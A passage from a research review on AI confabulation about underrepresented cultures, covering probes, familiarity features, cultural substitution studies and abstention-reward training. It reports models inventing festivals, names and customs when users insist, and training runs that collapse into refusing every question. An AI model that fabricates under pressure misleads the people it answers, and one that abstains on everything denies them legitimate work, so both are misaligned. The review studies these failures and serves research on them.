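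The total harm also depends on how often models decline to answer before the user insists. Suppose a model declines 5 of 100 requests about a well-documented culture and 40 of 100 about an underrepresented one, and invents an answer in 70% of those cases when the user insists. Insistence then adds 3.5 inventions about the first culture and 28 about the second, even though the model gives in at the same rate for both.

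The models that look most careful when asked once could change the most when a user insists, because they have more abstentions to overturn. On MSQA, the test that native speakers wrote about their own cultures, GPT-5.5 abstained on 1.7% of questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 38.8%. If insistence overturned half of these abstentions, GPT-5.5 would give less than one extra answer per 100 questions and Opus 4.7 about 19, some of them right.

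In a direct test, researchers would ask the same model about songs or festivals from well-represented and underrepresented cultures, including some that do not exist. Each time the model denied that one existed, half of the simulated users would insist that it did and the other half would only repeat the question. The second group would let researchers separate the effect of insistence from the effect of asking twice.

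## Evidence from inside the model: does it register what it does not know?

When a model invents a date for a village festival, its internal processing may fail to distinguish that festival from ones the model has read about, or it may distinguish them and the model produces a date anyway. In the first case, the model has to learn to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones before it can abstain selectively. In the second, it only has to use a distinction it already makes. Researchers examine the computations that precede an answer because the answer alone rarely shows which case applies.

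### Probes and false premises

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether a question is about a real person. The usual kind calculates a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the activations, and researchers fit the w's and b to labelled examples. A score above zero means "real". Training the probe does not change the language model. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations must contain the information, but the model may not use it.

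Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, trained probes to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and true statements from false ones. They built three datasets:

- **FreshQAParallel** pairs true-premise questions with false-premise versions, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" and "When did Google release ChatGPT?" It has 1,200 questions in each of eight languages, including Khmer and Lao.
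- **SeaRefuse** has about 1,200 test questions per language about real and invented people, places, organisations, events and works of art. The languages are English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese.
- **TrueFalseMultiLang** has 6,085 true and false statements in each of eight languages, six of them European.

Probes worked best in the middle and upper-middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, they transferred best between languages at the 19th layer, where a probe trained on English questions correctly classified 89% of English questions but only 79% of Khmer ones. Guessing would score 50%.

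On SeaRefuse, probes scored between 93% and 97%, but these scores may overstate how well the model detects invented things. In most of the test, GPT-4o wrote the questions about invented things, while the questions about real things came from existing datasets, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting GPT-4o's style. The rest of the test avoids this problem by putting invented names into existing questions, but the published scores combine both parts.

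The models' answers were much worse than the probes. These are the shares of false-premise questions that two Qwen models handled correctly, with and without a hint that the premise might be false:

| | English | Vietnamese | Khmer | Lao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.6% | 19.7% | 8.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with hint | 41.5% | 44.2% | 11.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5% | 61.9% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
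| Qwen2.5-72B with hint | 72.1% | 68.0% | 44.9% | 38.1% |

The percentages fit a set of 147 questions, so 0.7% is one correct answer. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models underuse the information in their activations. The gap between probes and answers supports this, but the improvement with the hint is weaker evidence. They gave the hint only with false-premise questions, so a model that became suspicious of every question would also have improved. Even with the hint, the larger model failed on most of the Lao questions, so some of its trouble in Lao must have another cause, such as missing facts or weak command of the language.

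### Moving a probe from one language to another

Labelled questions are scarce in Khmer and Lao, so Xiao and colleagues looked for ways to reuse probes from other languages. Their two methods adjust the activations and leave the probe alone. The following example uses invented activations with only two numbers each:

| | False premise | True premise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
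| Khmer | (5, 6) | (5, 4) | (5, 5) |
| Lao | (6, 5) | (4, 5) | (5, 5) |

Suppose the English probe predicts a false premise whenever the second number is above 2. It would then flag every Khmer and Lao question.

Mean shifting adds the difference between the averages, here (−4, −3), to every activation. The Khmer points move to (1, 3) and (1, 1), where the English ones are. The Lao points move to (2, 2) and (0, 2), which have the same second number, so the probe still can't separate them.

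Linear projection can also rotate and stretch the activations. It uses translations of the same questions to find the matrix W that brings the Lao activations closest to the English ones, by minimising ‖X_English − X_Lao W‖². In the example, the new first number is 0.2 times the old second number, and the new second number is the old first number minus 0.6 times the old second. This moves (6, 5) to (1, 3) and (4, 5) to (1, 1), so the English probe works again.

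Mean shifting closed much of the gap between languages, and linear projection closed nearly all of it. Mean shifting helped most in early layers. In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, it raised accuracy from 53.1% to 75.6% in the fourth layer but only from 85.3% to 86.5% in the 17th, where the languages were already closely aligned. Projection needs a few hundred translated questions. For Qwen2.5-14B, projecting Khmer activations onto Malay and using the Malay probe gave the best result in Khmer (88.2%), better than the probe trained on Khmer itself.

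Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to translate questions from Khmer into English, without giving it any answers. In the best layer, the probes' average accuracy across languages rose 2.3 points, to 88%.

These gains are all in probe accuracy, and a more accurate probe reduces invention only if something acts on its output. The Khmer and Lao questions are also translated from a general English set, so they test little knowledge of Khmer or Lao culture.

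### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by changing that signal. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into a few patterns, or features, from a large set. In Gemma 2, one feature was active on names the model knew facts about, such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on unfamiliar names, such as "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". Both features worked for basketball players, films, songs and cities.

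Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown things, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown. The features came from the base model, so chat training seems to have linked refusal to a distinction that already existed. But the strengthened signals were about twice the size of the model's normal activations, so the features may have less influence in normal use.

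Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a "known entity" feature suppresses this refusal. It answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines those about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When researchers activated the "known answer" features, it said that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention if the model recognises a name but has no other information about it. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

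This suggests that half-familiar names are the riskiest. The model should still refuse when asked about a festival that no training text mentions. If a few travel pages mention the festival, or its name resembles a better-known festival's, the name could suppress the refusal even though the model hasn't learned the date. That would fit Bang and colleagues' finding that models accepted fabrications most often about moderately famous places. But neither the Gemma study nor Anthropic's tested names from little-documented cultures.

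### Polish names

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) is the closest test of familiarity signals outside the English-speaking world. It uses 1,200 real names of Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, from famous to obscure, and 240 invented names. Bielik is a Polish model family, and PLLuM is a set of other developers' models trained further on Polish text. These are the results for the largest model in each of four families. A probe score of 50 is chance level.

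| | Bielik-11B | PLLuM-12B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score, real versus invented names | 93 | 90 | 87 | 86 |
| Correlation of the signal with page views, real names | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Refusals, real names | 0% | 0% | 44.4% | 0% |
| Refusals, invented names | 0% | 0% | 61.5% | 0% |

All four models carry a signal that separates real names from invented ones, yet three of them never refused in 1,600 answers each and described invented people as readily as real ones. These models underuse the signal, and they could abstain more on invented names without any extra knowledge of Poland.

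The second row shows that after training on Polish text, the signal in the two Polish-adapted models also rises with how well known a person or place is. Before its Polish training, the model from which PLLuM-12B was built had a correlation of only 0.10. A model trained on little text about a culture may therefore detect that a name is real without detecting how little information it has about that person or place, which matters when someone asks for details.

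Part of the signal comes from how the names are spelled. A classifier given only the spelling scored up to 79, so some invented names must look unusual. Brzezinka also warns that a model can register that someone exists without having any usable facts about them.

Gemma refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people but 3% of questions about cities, which looks like a policy of caution about biographies. Strengthening the familiarity signal reduced its refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and it wrote fluent biographies of them instead. Weakening the signal raised its refusal rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. The signal can therefore control refusal in this model, though the intervention was again strong.

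### Default cultures

A model may recognise that a question is about one country and still process it partly as a question about another. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder, itself a language model, to describe in words what each layer represents. They then asked three models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, questions in English about ten countries. In one example, a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, the descriptions mention Japan in layers 10 to 14 and Korea from layer 18. The model's eventual answer, a filled pancake called hotteok, appears at layer 22.

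In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the correct country first appeared on average at layer 12.8 for China and 21.9 for Algeria. In earlier layers, the descriptions often named the wider region or a related country, such as North Africa, Morocco or France for Algeria. They also named a default country, which was Japan for Llama and the United States for Gemma 3 4B. Averaged over all layers, the decoder identified Algeria 3% to 7% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 39% to 53% for Spain.

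This could plausibly lead a model to present a Moroccan custom as Algerian. It would also fit the wrong answers on MSQA, many of which named a better-known custom from the same region. But the decoder may fall back on its own defaults when the activations contain little about a country. The decoder does depend on its input, since the descriptions it produced from science-question activations matched the models' stated reasoning much less well. That control doesn't rule out a default for particular countries.

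The scores don't simply follow the amount of text either. The decoder identified the United States less often than Ethiopia in both Llama and Gemma. Yu and colleagues suggest that these models treat the United States as the unstated norm.

### Gods that models recognise but cannot name

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, argue that models encode cultural differences but lose them when they answer. They took 27 roles from mythology, such as the supreme sky god, and found the figure who fills each role in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Ukrainian and Mesopotamian. For 18 open models, they used a probe to identify the tradition from the model's activations for a sentence giving a figure's name and role. They also tested whether each model could choose the right name from ten, one per tradition, and whether it could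 produce the name itself.

| | Probe | Choosing the name | Producing the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 models | 79% | 67% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |

In every model, the most common outcome was that the probe was right and the model failed to produce the name. This happened for 65% of the figures on average.

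The comparison exaggerates the loss because the probe is given the name, while the model has to supply it. Someone can know that Mokosh is a Slavic goddess without being able to name her when asked. The probe could also rely on spelling, which alone identified the tradition 60% of the time. But Gemma-4-31B was far more accurate at choosing the name than the probe was at identifying the tradition, so the probe does not fully measure what a model encodes.

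The multiple-choice test is a better comparison, but it is easier than it looks because each list contains only one Norse name, so a model can choose correctly without knowing that figure's role. When the model has to produce a name itself, it can give a defensible answer and still be marked wrong. For example, the expected answer for the Norse sky god is Thor, although Chelombitko and colleagues acknowledge that the chief sky god is Odin.

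Even so, a gap as wide as Gemma's, from 95% to 43%, suggests that models often recognise names they can't recall, and a user who asks for song titles needs recall. The wrong answers also varied widely. When a model was wrong under all five wordings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, which suggests that models don't usually replace a little-known god with one particular famous one. In the multiple-choice test, however, Greek names accounted for 49% of the errors on Roman figures. Some failures were refusals or hedges, so the study does not give a confabulation rate.

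Changing the language of the question recovered some names. Asking in English worked better for Greek and Egyptian figures, by 24 and 18 percentage points, while asking in Chinese and Finnish worked better for figures from those traditions, by 7 and 6 points. Counting a name as recovered if either language produced it raised the recovery rate 8 points above that of the better single language, but a user who gets two different names still has to know which is right.

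### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

For well-documented facts, much of the problem is that models cannot reliably recall what they have encoded. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the article text that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. Popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in encoding but often by more than 25 points in recall.

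The definitions account for some of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four of another set. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, 99% of facts would count as encoded and 66% as known, even with no real difference between storage and recall. Results for the same fact are surely related, so the true effect is smaller. But the definitions alone don't easily explain why reasoning helps. Arif and colleagues' experiments also suggest that models can fail to recall what they have stored. Once researchers blocked a user's false claim, models recovered most of the customs they knew.

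This explanation does not extend to subjects that little has been written about. Every fact in Calderon and colleagues' test has a Wikipedia article behind it, and every god in the mythology study has a body of writing about it. That study's ten traditions include none from sub-Saharan Africa, Polynesia or the Indigenous Americas. If no training text mentions a valley's harvest songs, a model has no knowledge of them to use. At most, it could have a signal that the subject is unfamiliar and fail to use that.

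Some evidence suggests that this sign is clearest where the model knows least. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divided the errors of two small open models into two kinds by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name. If the answer's probabilities changed a lot, the error depended on something the model had learned about the subject. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. If the probabilities changed little, the answer was close to a guess unrelated to the subject.

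Methods that read Llama-3-8B's internal signals scored 86 to 93 at detecting the unrelated guesses, but only 48 to 69 at detecting errors built on real associations, because these errors resemble correct recall inside the model. Unrelated guesses made up 94% of all answers about the least popular subjects and 34% of those about the most popular. Errors built on real associations made up 1% and 14%, respectively.

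A model could therefore be better at abstaining about an obscure village festival than at avoiding false statements about a famous one. The exception would be an obscure custom that resembles a well-known one nearby. If the model describes the well-known custom instead, its activations may look much like those of a correct answer, and a probe would miss the error.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and only indirectly whether the answer is true. If many websites repeat a traveller's mistake, a model recalling it would produce signals that look like knowledge. Neither the signals nor a web search can distinguish a real rite that nobody has written down from an invented one. The signals could lead a model to say it has no information about a festival, but they are not grounds for denying that the festival exists.

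## What members of the cultures find, and reports from real use

Someone who grew up with a custom can often confirm that it exists, even if nobody has written it down. People from a culture can also judge a model's stories, recipes and pictures, where the model supplies the details and no answer key exists.

### Stories set in Indian towns

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people from 71 places in India to check stories set in the city, town or village they knew well. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 540 stories in English and 13 other languages of the region. Each person read five stories, marked every passage that seemed wrong or out of place, and explained why. They marked 2,925 passages, about 5.4 per story, and 88% of the stories had at least one.

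The 88% covers more than confabulation. Only two of the seven main categories consist of false statements about the culture or the place. These are cultural inaccuracies, such as a wedding ritual given to the wrong community, and factual errors, such as a desert at the edge of Jodhpur. The others are clichés, unlikely scenes, vague descriptions, language mistakes and breaks in logic. A cliché can be true. One reader objected to a South Indian family waking to the smell of filter coffee, though many such families do drink it.

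The published averages imply that cultural inaccuracies made up at least 15% of the marked passages in English, but at most about 7% in nine languages with less text. Cultural inaccuracy was the most common category in English, at 0.8 passages per story. It averaged 0.7 in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil, and 0.4 in the nine languages with less text. But the total number of marked passages was 56% higher in those first four languages than in English, and four times as high in the other nine. Because the nine had the highest total, they must have averaged at least 5.4 marked passages per story.

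Language mistakes account for most of the increase, so the higher totals mainly show that models write these languages badly, not that they invent more about the culture. Bhagat and colleagues attribute the drop in cultural inaccuracies to a drop in cultural detail, since stories in the last group mentioned about 11 fewer dishes, garments, rituals and similar items than English ones. This can explain only part of the drop. Stories averaged about 70 such items, so the detail fell by roughly a sixth while the inaccuracies halved. Readers who met a grammar mistake in every other paragraph may also have marked fewer cultural mistakes.

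The comparison between large and small places is better evidence of thin knowledge. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had a median of one more marked passage than stories set in cities of over a million. Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors rose most, and logical errors showed no consistent trend, as expected if models know less about small towns. The effect is modest. For a randomly chosen small-town story and big-city story, the chance that the small-town story has more marked passages is 21 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. The test does not adjust for the language of the story, though language alone would mostly add language mistakes.

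Which model looks best depends on the denominator:

| Model | Marked passages per story | Cultural items per story | Share of items misrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% |

Llama had the fewest marked passages per story, but it also mentioned the fewest cultural details, and the share it got wrong was nearly twice Gemini's. Vague stories can keep a model's error count low, but the people in the study disliked vagueness too.

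Only one person read each story, so the results depend heavily on individual judgement. When pairs of reviewers later checked questions based on the marked passages, they agreed about 82% of the time on whether the expected answer was correct.

A request for a story also invites invention, so a model that makes up a market in one has not necessarily presented it as fact. Some of the prompts also presupposed that what they asked about existed. For example, one asked for a story about a teenager whose school project is on a legendary hero from their culture. None of the prompts offered a way to decline, and the study had no neutral version for comparison, so it cannot show how much the presupposition increased invention.

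### Whether the models knew better

Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked passages into 1,683 questions that make sense without the story, such as where in Manipur a certain statue stands. On average, the six models correctly answered 76.9% of the English questions and 59.8% of those in the other languages. They did about as well on questions drawn from stories they had written themselves (76% and 60%). The researchers conclude that missing knowledge does not explain most of the errors in the stories.

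This agrees with the evidence that models often fail to use what they have learned, but the figures probably overstate how often this happens. A question about the statue prompts the model to recall the relevant fact, while writing a story doesn't prompt it to check. About 43% of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, compared with 28% in the other languages, so guessing helped more in English. Some questions only asked which of two sentences was a cliché. The method also works better for errors that are easy to turn into questions, such as a misplaced statue, than for inventions such as a warrior who never existed.

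### What models put in the gaps

Some of the details that readers marked seem to be invented. One story described a Bodo warrior called Ongzo, but the reader knew of no such person. Another called the wrap-around skirt of Manipur a "mei-yu", when its name is phanek. A third had students perform the "Onam Ottam", supposedly a traditional dance for the festival of Onam that imitates a galloping horse, but the reader said that Onam has no such dance. The name resembles Ottamthullal, a real performing art that, like Onam, comes from Kerala, so the model may have partly based the dance on it.

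Other details are real but belong to a neighbouring region. One story described bisi bele bath, a rice dish from Karnataka, as a speciality of Andhra. In another, a man in Odisha played the dotara instead of the local kendra, and the reader placed the dotara in Bengal and Bihar. These errors are harder for an outsider to notice, because a search will show that the dish or instrument exists.

Models also mix up neighbouring countries in recipes. Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026), in *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, asked eight open models for national versions of 500 dishes, then checked which country the model named in the recipe's title. The title named the wrong country in 25% to 50% of cases when the prompt left out the dish's origin, and in 15% to 40% even when the prompt included the requested country. Most errors stayed within one region. China often replaced Taiwan and Japan, Morocco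 replaced Tunisia, and Italy or Mexico replaced Spain.

The true error rates are probably lower. Tunisians and Moroccans both make couscous, so either country can be a fair answer when the prompt doesn't name one. The title of a Jamaican version of a Moroccan dish could reasonably mention either country. The countries that came up most often in the errors were also the most common in the dataset, which gave them more chances to appear. Japan and Spain are also well known, so even a well-documented cuisine can be misattributed to a neighbouring country.

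In recipes, models often seem to fall back on generic ingredients. Carichon and colleagues found that models mostly used ingredients that human cooks also used, but left out many that belong to the original dish. Onion, garlic, salt, pepper and oil appeared everywhere. Coverage of the original ingredients was lowest for East Asia and South America.

Image generators did something similar in an earlier study, *World Wide Dishes*. In 2024, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024), in *The World Wide Recipe*, collected 765 dishes from volunteers around the world. They gave dish names to three image generators and had people from six countries judge the pictures. These are the results for DALL-E 3:

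| | Picture shows food | Picture shows the right dish |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 100% | 83.2% |
| South Africa | 81.3% | 54.1% |
| Kenya | 81.4% | 39.3% |
| Algeria | 95.2% | 28.8% |
| Nigeria | 95.3% | 15.6% |
| Cameroon | 94.7% | 14.6% |

When image generators failed on an African dish, they tended to draw a soup or stew with random vegetables. Many pictures of Nigerian and Cameroonian food showed a rough clay bowl, whether or not the dish is served in one. Reviewers called 36% of DALL-E 3's pictures of Nigerian food disturbing, compared with 1% of the American ones, and an accuracy score doesn't measure this harm.

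Some reviewers may have been stricter than others, but the gap between the United States and the African countries is far too large for that to explain it. The researchers did not test whether the generators would decline to draw an unfamiliar dish, so the table shows only how often they got a dish wrong.

Of the 765 dishes in the same project, 462 had no match in a larger dataset drawn from Wikipedia. Some of these are probably spelling differences, but others are real gaps in the written record. For three distinct Nigerian dishes, adalu, úkwà and akìdì, the Wikipedia-based dataset has only one entry, "pottage", which it assigns to many countries and illustrates with a photograph of potato pottage with truffle. It has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta. A model trained on such a record would learn the generic version from the start, rather than substituting it for a specific dish.

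### Bengali questions in two languages

Hasan, Naswan and colleagues (2026), in *When English Rewrites Local Knowledge*, looked for substitutions of this kind in answers to direct questions. Their dataset, CulturalNB, has 717 questions about Bengali history, religion, crafts and other subjects, each in both Bangla and English. One is about the name of the special towel that weavers in Jugihat make, the Buti Gamcha. GPT-5.4 called it the "Jugihat Gamcha", which joins the place name to the word for towel. A model can produce an answer like that without knowing anything about the towel, and an outsider has no reason to doubt it.

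The main measure covers questions on local or contested matters where the model's answer reveals a gap in its knowledge. It is the share of those in which the model replaced the local answer with a more widely known or more generic one. Two language models judged the answers of all nine models in the study. A Bengali evaluator also judged two of the models in Bangla. These are the substitution rates for those two:

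| Language and judge | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla, judged by GPT-5.4-mini | 21.3% | 32.2% |
| Bangla, judged by Mistral Small 4 | 52.2% | 56.7% |
| Bangla, judged by the Bengali evaluator | 74.5% | 63.2% |
| English, judged by GPT-5.4-mini | 43.0% | 61.6% |
| English, judged by Mistral Small 4 | 69.4% | 68.6% |

The human evaluator, who knows the culture, found two to three and a half times as many substitutions as GPT-5.4-mini did. GPT-5.4-mini rated GPT-5.4, a model from its own family, better than Claude, but the human evaluator rated it worse. The exact figures are uncertain because there was only one evaluator, but the disagreement is a serious problem for studies that rely on automatic judges alone.

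Both automatic judges found more substitution in English than in Bangla for all nine models. The effect is probably real, although no human checked the English answers. It means a user who asks about Bengal in English is more likely to get the outsider's version when the model lacks the local one.

The measure is poorly suited to questions about abstention, however. The judges' instructions say that a proper abstention does not count as a knowledge gap, so the measure mostly excludes abstentions. They also list replacement with a global answer as one sign of a gap, so part of the result follows from the definition. The rate therefore describes what wrong answers look like, not how often models give them. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which Hasan and colleagues cite, found that models abstained less reliably on questions about African and Asian countries. If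 that still holds, models would invent more about those countries both because they know less and because they are worse at abstaining.

In a second run, the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer. GPT-5.4's substitution rate in English, as scored by GPT-5.4-mini, then rose from 43.0% to 60.5%. Hasan and colleagues take the persistence of high rates as evidence that missing knowledge is not the only cause. They may be right, but the rise does not mean that the passage did harm, because the number of gaps, which is the rate's denominator, also changes. Suppose a model shows 100 gaps without the passage and makes 43 substitutions. With the passage, it shows only the 20 hardest gaps and makes 12 substitutions. The rate rises from 43% to 60%, although the number of substitutions falls by almost three quarters.

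### Machine-made text in small Wikipedias

Machine-made text has visibly damaged small editions of Wikipedia. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that when Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition about four years earlier, he began by deleting almost everything in it. That was before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots like it cannot have produced what he removed.

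The Wikimedia Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia, for reasons set out in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Experimental Greenlandic translation programs, and later tools such as Google Translate, had filled articles with text that was often nonsense.

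Other Wikipedia editions have the same problem as the Greenlandic one. Volunteers who work on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine checked the edition in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained uncorrected machine-translated passages. English Wikipedia, by contrast, has enough editors to set rules and enforce them. In March 2026 it prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own text or translate from other editions.

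The estimates above count machine translations, but not how many of them contain false statements about local life, such as invented customs. An article about Saturn in broken Greenlandic harms the language but makes no false claim about Greenland. The estimates also do not cover what the people who made the pages typed, so they cannot show whether user pressure played any part.

Cases like these also come to light only when someone who can read the language takes the trouble to object. For a long time, hardly anyone did so in Greenlandic. An edition with no complaints may be in good order, or it may have no competent readers. Reported cases are therefore useful for learning what goes wrong and who notices, but counting them would be a poor way to measure how often models invent things, because the count would probably be lowest for some of the languages with the worst text.

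### How invented text can return as training data

For a language with few speakers, Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source of online text for training models. MIT Technology Review describes how this can create a loop. Someone who does not speak the language publishes a machine translation, and nobody corrects it. The next generation of models picks up the page's errors, and people then use those models to make more pages.

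How much this matters depends on how much of an edition is uncorrected machine translation and how much of a developer's text in that language comes from the edition. If those shares are 50% and 60%, then 30% of the model's training text in the language is machine-translated. The same number of bad pages in English would be a tiny share of the training text, because there is so much other English text.

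Invented customs could return in the same way. Suppose a model makes up a date for a village festival that had no written date, and a travel blog publishes it. A later model that repeats the date is then recalling its training data accurately. A web search would find the blog and seem to confirm the date, and, as with the traveller's mistake, the model's internal signals wouldn't help detect the error either.

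Good evidence supports parts of this loop, but not all of it. The estimates from small Wikipedias show that plenty of machine-made text exists where developers are likely to collect it. Other work suggests that the content of a Wikipedia edition shapes what models produce. Hasan and colleagues cite *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2024), in which Naous, Ryan and colleagues found a Western bias even in models trained only on Arabic and traced part of it to the content of Arabic Wikipedia. That study looked at the make-up of the edition, not at machine-made errors in it.

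None of this measures how much worse a model becomes after training on such pages. Developers can filter out poor text, but a filter for Greenlandic needs a person or tool that can recognise good Greenlandic. To measure the effect, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the machine-made pages and one without, and ask speakers of the language to compare the outputs. They would also have to plant a few invented customs in the pages, because otherwise they could not tell whether a model had learned a false custom from its training text or made it up.

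## Training experiments: rewarding "I don't know"

Three of the four models that answered questions about Polish names described invented people as readily as real ones, although their internal signals differed between the two. Ordinary training does little to make models act on such signals, because it rewards a lucky guess more than an abstention. Several research groups have changed the training so that "I don't know" sometimes earns the highest reward, but it is hard to keep models from giving that answer to every question.

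### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

Early methods used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model every question in the training set and sorted the questions by whether it answered correctly. Their main version kept the correct answer to every question and added "I am sure" if the model had got it right or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. They also tried replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty. Later researchers mostly use the name R-Tuning for training on "I don't know" labels.

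LLaMA-7B refused 95% to 99% of questions in three unanswerable sets, some about made-up concepts, after R-Tuning, compared with 18% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But a model that refused everything would score 100% on this test. In *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on "I don't know" labels for factual questions also abstained on 91% of a set of maths problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 83% to 2%. The labels can also go out of date, because researchers set them before training and training changes what the model can answer.

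### Three rewards instead of two

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

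Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model is asked for a festival's date eight times, and it answers wrongly six times and abstains twice.

| | Two rewards | Three rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each wrong answer | −1 | −1 |
| Reward for each abstention | −1 | 0 |
| Average reward | −1 | −0.75 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | 0 | −0.58 |
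| Advantage of an abstention | 0 | +1.73 |

With two possible rewards, all eight answers score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. Adding a third reward gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.43, and training pushes the model towards abstaining.

If one of the six wrong answers had been right, abstaining would still have a positive advantage (+0.71), but the right answer would have a larger one (+2.12). Abstaining has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, so this scheme has a built-in confidence threshold of 50%.

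Wei and colleagues trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B when it answered from memory, as shares of all questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
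| Reinforcement learning, two rewards | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three rewards | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Three rewards removed more than half of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell further, from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right answers also fell more, from 22.7% to 18.6%. When the researchers supplied retrieved documents, Llama's accuracy rose as well, from 37.7% to 44.4%.

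The result most relevant to topics a model knows little about comes from a subset of questions that almost no method got right, even with documents. On these questions, the model trained with three rewards abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time. Models trained only for accuracy were wrong on nearly all of them.

### How training collapses into silence

The same scheme can make a model abstain on every question. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the abstention trap in *KARL*. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, like the festival example, and training on each of these groups reinforces abstaining. The model then abstains more and has fewer chances to find right answers. Once all the answers in a group are abstentions, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and learning stops. In one of their runs, with a batch size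 of 64, the model quickly reached 100% abstention.

A poor grader can have a similar effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced their usual language-model grader with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of questions, but its published score implies that it got none right. A checker that rejects correct answers because of their wording makes answering look worse than it is. This could be a particular problem for little-documented cultures, since the name of a festival or song may have several spellings and the grader may accept only one.

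KARL's remedy has two parts. The first is a reward that depends on the whole group:

- If at least one answer is right, right answers earn 1 point, while wrong answers and abstentions both lose 1.
- If no answer is right, abstentions earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1.

The second part is to train in two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use a simpler scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups with no right answer have no effect. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. When Gao and colleagues used the simpler scheme for all questions in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because it produced no abstentions to reward.

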